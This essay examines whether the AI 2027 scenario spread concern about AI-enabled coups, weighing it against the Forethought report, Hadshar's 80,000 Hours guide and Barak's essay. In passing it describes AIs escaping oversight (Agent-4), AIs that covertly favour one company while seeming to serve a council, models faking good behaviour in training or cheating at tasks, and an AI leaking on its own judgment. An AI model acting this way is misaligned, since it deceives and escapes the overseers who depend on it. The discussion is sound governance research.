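When Kokotajlo and colleagues invited sceptics to make bets, most offers were about whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028, and the team asked for bets on other questions, such as what would happen if it did. The critics they answered in the same post argued about tariffs on data centres, bottlenecks in research, the gap between test scores and real work, and whether China would catch up. The forecaster Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova discussed whether an AI could manipulate people. None of these criticisms was mainly about who would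 command an obedient AI. The team chose which critics to answer, but it had little reason to leave out a good objection about power.

The layout of AI 2027 may have contributed to this. The sections on power grabs and on who rules the future are in boxes readers have to click open, while the date is in the title. A date is also easier to argue about than a committee that might exist two years later.

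Lifland was disappointed that the scenario had inspired so little high-quality work, including alternative scenarios. But he thought that people who became interested in AI safety through AI 2027 probably had a clearer picture of the danger than those who came to it in other ways.

### Did readers see it as a warning about China?

The critic SE Gyges argues that most people took AI 2027 as a recommendation, and as a warning about competition with China more than about unsafe AI. If so, Kokotajlo mostly failed at what he set out to do. Gyges blames the story itself, because the arms race drives the plot and Alexander's rewriting made it feel like a techno-thriller. Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, while American AI is aligned in one, which makes safety and an American victory look like the same goal. Gyges also complains that AI 2027 buries a more important concern, that a company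 might be trying to dominate the world.

Gyges cites Vance's answer as evidence, and it does fit the claim, because Vance's first thought about a pause was that China might not join. In the slowdown ending, America slows down while China carries on, and humanity survives. If that ending had persuaded Vance, he might have mentioned it.

But his fear of China was consistent with the story. OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down, and Kokotajlo told Patel that it would be "quite bad" if China reached superintelligence first.

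Another reader thought Gyges was unfair to Vance. American policymakers have treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade, so it may be progress that a Vice President was unsure about a pause and did not reject it. Nobody knows what he would have said before he read AI 2027. Douthat had also just brought up the arms race in his question.

The rest of the evidence gives Gyges limited support. The arms race gets less space than deceptive AI in the Douthat interview, and much less than the speed of AI progress in the Patel interview. In the video, Floyd tells viewers that the problem is competition when the stakes are so high, and that no single country is evil. Even so, 80,000 Hours lists the US-China framing as one of four complaints from the video's commenters. Those viewers noticed the rivalry but did not simply conclude that America must win.

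Gyges's description therefore fits Vance better than it fits the wider audience. But the Vice President's reading matters more than most people's, and it affects how he might judge the Oversight Committee. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese victory may see a small group of Americans controlling the best AI as protection.

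## Did the scenario spread coup concern among AI safety researchers?

Some AI safety researchers worried about AI-enabled coups before AI 2027 appeared, and several later works on concentrated power draw mainly on other sources. The scenario may still have introduced many of its readers to the idea of such coups. But when researchers mention AI 2027, they tend to use it as an example of misalignment.

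### Concern before April 2025

People at leading AI companies feared a dictatorship long before AI 2027. In a 2017 email that the scenario cites, Ilya Sutskever warned Elon Musk and Sam Altman about an "AGI dictatorship". But OpenAI's founders were arguing about who should control their company, not working out how its head might take over a country, and a better company structure seemed to be the answer.

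*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argued that advanced AI could keep an institution and its values in place for an extremely long time. Hadshar recommends the paper in *Extreme power concentration*, a guide to the problem for 80,000 Hours, to readers who want to know how bad concentrated power could be. She also recommends an essay by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann on the long-term risks from malevolent people. The main worry, she writes, is that although human dictators die, a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values permanently.

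This earlier work focused more on why a seizure of power would matter so much than on how one might happen. Finnveden later helped to explain how as a co-author of the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups. According to Davidson and colleagues, he and Davidson did most of the research while they worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy did not endorse their conclusions, but the field's institutions were already paying staff to study coups.

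Davidson and Hadshar had also written the paper *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, which was online by February 2025. Merging Western AI projects would determine how many people controlled the technology, so they were already working on one of the main problems in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

Davidson and colleagues thank 38 people by name for commenting on the Forethought report. Some, such as Erica De Bruin, study coups. Others are known for work on misalignment, including Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. Most of them presumably saw a draft before AI 2027 came out, because the report followed so soon afterwards. At least some misalignment specialists therefore probably did not learn of the argument from the scenario, though commenting on a draft does not mean they agreed with it.

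A third publication from April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, also warned of coups with hardly any accomplices. Girish Sastry, who co-wrote it, is among the people Davidson and colleagues thank. Three teams published similar warnings within a month, and research of this kind takes far longer than that.

### Twelve days apart

The Forethought report's reference list makes it very unlikely that AI 2027 led to the report, even though the scenario appeared first, on 3 April 2025, and the report followed on 15 April.

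Davidson and colleagues give access dates for many of their online sources, most of them between late January and 11 April 2025. Two are from September 2023, though the authors may have carried those over from an earlier project. Much of the work was therefore under way at least two months before AI 2027 came out. They were still consulting sources eight days after its release, so they had time to cite it, but their reference list doesn't include it.

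The two teams did exchange ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the report, and AI 2027 links to it. The report came out after the scenario, so Kokotajlo and colleagues either knew it was coming or added the link later.

Forethought's report probably influenced AI 2027's account of how a coup would work more than the reverse. The scenario's appendix is much shorter than the report, and a short summary usually follows the longer research. However, nobody has published the drafts, and Kokotajlo could have reached similar conclusions on his own.

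AI 2027 may have brought the argument about coups from a small group of specialists to people who would never read a long report on the subject, but it did not start this line of research.

### Did the scenario change anyone's mind?

The best evidence would be a researcher's statement that AI 2027 had made them worry about coups. It would be stronger if the researcher explained which part persuaded them, because a reader could finish the scenario more worried about AI in general without thinking much about the committee.

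Scott Alexander's list of what he learned from working on the scenario comes close to a test of whether it spread concern about coups. The list has no heading for concentrated power, which suggests that the work did not change his mind about it, though he may have been worried already.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI offers more useful evidence, because he discusses both AI 2027 and concentrated power in the same essay. In Barak (2026), *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he describes five ways in which the arrival of very capable AI could go badly:

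- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon.
- Misaligned AI harms people or takes power from them.
- A few people gain control of the United States or another democracy.
- Authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones.
- Several smaller problems combine into a disaster with no single cause, which he calls a "hot mess".

Barak uses AI 2027's sequence of ever less trustworthy agents to illustrate the danger of misaligned AI. He finds it much more realistic than the story in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. But he thinks such a sequence has become less likely. Today's models may cheat at a task or break an obvious rule to finish it, but they do not generally pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal, so he expects developers can still use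 AIs to monitor other AIs.

He then turns to concentrated power, which particularly worries him, without mentioning AI 2027 or its committee. He writes that a future under "a small group of unelected humans" would be bad even if everyone were well off. That almost describes the slowdown ending, so the scenario would have been an obvious example.

His reasons come from elsewhere, including his own earlier warning about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", meaning AI officials who would never leak, resign or blow the whistle if a government told them to pursue its opponents. He adds that lawmakers did not anticipate AI when they wrote surveillance laws, and that Congress and the courts have been slower than the executive branch to adopt it.

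Barak also disagrees with the Forethought report's suggestion that AIs should alert independent people if somebody asks for help with a coup. He does not want an "AI Snowden" that decides on its own to leak classified information. He thinks an AI would often know too little to judge whether it was taking part in a power grab, and that companies have no democratic mandate to build one that acts on such judgements. He would rather give strong AI to courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens, so that people do the overseeing. A researcher who had simply absorbed the argument from either publication would probably not have reached these conclusions.

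When the AI Futures Project comes up in connection with power, it is because of its later work. Barak was "pleasantly surprised" that Plan A would also spread power more widely, which suggests that he had not previously associated pauses in AI development with that aim.

Judging by his essay, Barak, a well-informed reader, took mainly a story about misalignment from AI 2027. He may also have learned something from the scenario's committee without remembering the source. One essay is not enough to show how a whole field thinks.

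### What did later work draw on?

Citations are weaker evidence than testimony. An author may cite a work without being persuaded by it, or omit a famous one because readers already know it. But citations do show which sources an author found useful enough to recommend.

80,000 Hours made the most popular video about AI 2027 and rates concentrated power among the world's most pressing problems, but its guide does not name AI 2027 in the text. The reading list on power grabs opens with the Forethought report, followed by an interview with Davidson. Hadshar also recommends *The intelligence curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, which argues that governments may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, and *Gradual disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, which covers how people could lose influence without anybody seizing it.

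Hadshar naturally puts the Forethought report first, since she co-wrote it. She would have been worried about coups even without AI 2027. Her choices are better evidence of what 80,000 Hours was willing to publish than of how a newcomer might discover the subject.

The AI Futures Project has one entry on the list, Alex Kastner's story about a chief executive who secretly takes over the world. The story is the clearest link between AI 2027 and later work on coups, although it took mainly its setting from the scenario and got much of its argument from Forethought.

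In a footnote, Hadshar names six organisations that have researched the problem or taken an interest in it. They do not include the AI Futures Project, but they do include Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which are best known for work on deceptive and uncontrolled AI. Concern about coups had therefore reached organisations that worked mainly on misalignment, whatever the cause.

Hadshar's guide also includes its own scenario, which resembles AI 2027. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds an AI that can do research as well as human scientists. Its rivals, including some in China, are months behind. The US government responds by putting all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems and AI advisers.

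By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers and controls most of the tax base. When the President tries to stop Apex from merging with a competitor, the council's economic models predict that China will overtake America, and he backs down. The AIs have been quietly favouring Apex, but weaker AIs cannot detect this. By 2035 the company's executives could openly take control of the council, but they don't need to.

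The Oversight Council closely resembles AI 2027's Oversight Committee, but the resemblance doesn't prove borrowing. Both stories need an institution that joins companies to the government, and people were discussing one before either story appeared. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that a commission that advises Congress on China had called in 2024 for an AI programme like the Manhattan Project. The stories also involve different dangers. AI 2027's committee worries that one of its members will misuse an obedient AI, while Apex controls the council through AIs that only seem to serve the council. The second idea is closer to the Forethought report.

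Hadshar does not mention AI 2027 in her interview with 80,000 Hours either. The interviewer recommends an episode with Davidson for more about military coups. Hadshar does discuss *The intelligence curse*, and says she has talked to the researchers who wrote *Gradual disempowerment* about whether it matters if humans or AIs end up with the power.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's paper on a centralised AI project plans for the kind of project that AI 2027 describes. Lifland commented on the paper, but its main text does not name the scenario. Hastings-Woodhouse lists five crises for which a government should prepare: a pause in the American project, a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, the theft of a model and an "internal coup". She gives the coup only a few sentences and leaves the broader problem of concentrated power outside the paper's scope.

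Misalignment gets much more attention than coups. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts that could stop the training or use of a dangerous model. One precedent it cites is an American nuclear safety board. The Senate must approve that board's five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. These rules would also have made AI 2027's committee less closed. But the paper recommends a board of experts mainly because they could judge whether an AI was safe. It limits the board to technical questions partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful.

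| Work | Connection with AI 2027 | Treatment of concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, April 2025 | Kokotajlo and Lifland commented; no entry in the reference list | The whole subject |
| *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, September 2025 | Lifland commented; the main text does not name the scenario | One of five crises, otherwise outside its scope |
| Hadshar's guide for 80,000 Hours | Not named; recommends a story set in its world | The whole subject, with the Forethought report first on the reading list |
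| Barak, July 2026 | An example of misalignment | One of five dangers, with reasons of his own |

A small circle of people produced these works. Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, commented on two of them. Hadshar wrote one and co-wrote another. People who read each other's drafts easily pick up each other's ideas, and much of that influence goes uncited.

### Did it strengthen the focus on misalignment?

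AI 2027 could even have made coups seem less important relative to misalignment. A reader who compares extinction in one ending with prosperity in the other may conclude that misalignment is the danger and that the committee's power is worth accepting to avoid it.

Summaries of the scenario can reinforce this. One that accompanied the Effective Altruism Forum's post *AI 2027 What Superintelligence Looks Like* describes OpenBrain as a corporation of AIs under a shrinking number of sidelined humans, then covers Agent-4's efforts to escape oversight and how quickly each level of ability might follow the last. In this summary, the humans at the top are losing power to the AI, and what they might do with that power hardly matters.

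By 2026, some summaries emphasized the committee more. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing Plan A on the same forum, wrote of an "irreversible concentration of power", as the AI Futures Project now did too. Axios also listed concentrated AI power among the problems Plan A was meant to reduce. This emphasis seems to follow a change in how the authors presented their work, so it is poor evidence that readers had seen the slowdown ending as a concentration of power from the start.

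AI takeover is still 80,000 Hours' "top rated problem", according to Hadshar, who places human power grabs close behind. As of September 2025, she knew of only a few dozen people working on the risk that AI would concentrate power, and fewer doing so full time. The only public funding round she knew of was worth $4 million.

These figures show that AI 2027 had not produced a large new field within five months. They are weaker evidence of how many people were worried, because researchers need time to change jobs and find funding, and 80,000 Hours advised most people to keep the danger in mind without working on it directly, since clumsy efforts could backfire.

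The scenario may also have helped coup research indirectly. Most of AI 2027 argues that AI could soon speed up its own development and let one company pull far ahead. Readers who accept this argument already accept some of the Forethought report's most contested premises, even if the committee made no impression on them.

This would help some arguments about power more than others, because a head of state who demands loyal military AIs does not need one company to be far ahead. Readers who learned from AI 2027 to associate danger with one company pulling far ahead might therefore overlook the danger from the President.

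Hadshar points out that the same audits help against both dangers, so focusing on one need not mean neglecting the other. A researcher who took up auditing because of Agent-4 would also be helping to prevent coups, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

### Other explanations for the growing concern

The Forethought report is the most direct rival explanation. Later authors recommend it by name, and it gives researchers what they need to start work, including definitions, several paths to a coup and a list of safeguards. AI 2027's appendix offers only a few paragraphs. The report has fewer readers than the scenario, but a small specialist audience can matter more in shaping what specialists believe.

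American politics probably also contributed. Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025, and people who feared that he would weaken the limits on presidential power had a reason to think about AI in government. Barak writes that any democracy can slide into authoritarianism, with or without AI, and that many people worry about this. But politics in 2025 cannot explain *AGI and Lock-in*, which appeared two years earlier, or the quarrels at OpenAI in 2017.

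Political influence is also hard to trace because researchers have reasons to play it down. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that her guide began as a piece about AI-enabled coups. She changed the subject to extreme power concentration partly because she had come to care more about other causes of it, such as wealth and control of information. She also thought "coups" was a "spicy" word that might divide readers along party lines. She advises others that "boring is good". Measuring concern by counting the word "coup" would therefore miss her guide's main subject, and work written this way would contain few complaints about a particular President.

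Events in the AI industry, such as Anthropic's limits on access to Mythos and the fight over Fable, gave people further reasons to worry. The two forum writers who connected Mythos to the Forethought report were applying a theory they already had to a real company. Concern that grew in 2026 may owe more to these events than to a scenario published the year before.

A common source explains the close timing in April 2025 better than any of these. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Davidson and Finnveden belonged to the same community, read some of the same work and expected AI to take over AI research. That expectation naturally raises the question of who will command the resulting AIs. Several of them could have come to this question at about the same time, and talking to each other would have brought their answers closer together.

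These explanations can all be partly right. A researcher might have read a draft of the Forethought report in March, seen AI 2027 in April and become seriously worried after the fight over Fable. They might name whichever they remembered best when asked what changed their mind.

### What data would settle the question?

Pollsters could ask AI safety researchers to rank the ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe, and compare the answers with their views before April 2025. A survey of AI experts in general would reveal little about safety researchers' views, since *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

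The field's small size makes a change in concern about coups hard to detect. Suppose the share of safety researchers who ranked coups among their three greatest worries rose from 20% to 30%. With separate random samples before and after the scenario's publication, each survey would need about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Surveying the same people both times would require fewer, but only works if they were surveyed before publication.

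Even a clear rise would not show that AI 2027 caused it. Suppose the share rose from 20% to 35% among people who had read the scenario, and from 20% to 32% among people who had not. Only the extra three percentage points among readers might then be a direct effect of reading it. Even those could have another cause, since people who read AI 2027 probably also read more about AI in general. The comparison could also understate the scenario's influence, because some non-readers may have picked up its ideas from colleagues.

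Some useful records probably already exist. The AI Futures Project may know how many visitors opened the appendix on power grabs, and Forethought may know how many people reached its report from the appendix's link. The case that AI 2027 amplified concern about coups would be much stronger if a hundred thousand people had opened the appendix than if only a few hundred had. Dated drafts of both publications would show which team first wrote down their shared ideas.

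Forum discussions from April 2025 could show what early readers noticed without prompting. Someone could count the comments about the committee and those about misalignment or the dates, then check whether the people who mentioned the committee had written about coups before. Funders could also ask applicants for grants on concentrated power where they first encountered the problem. The field had only a few dozen people by late 2025, so asking all of them would not take long.
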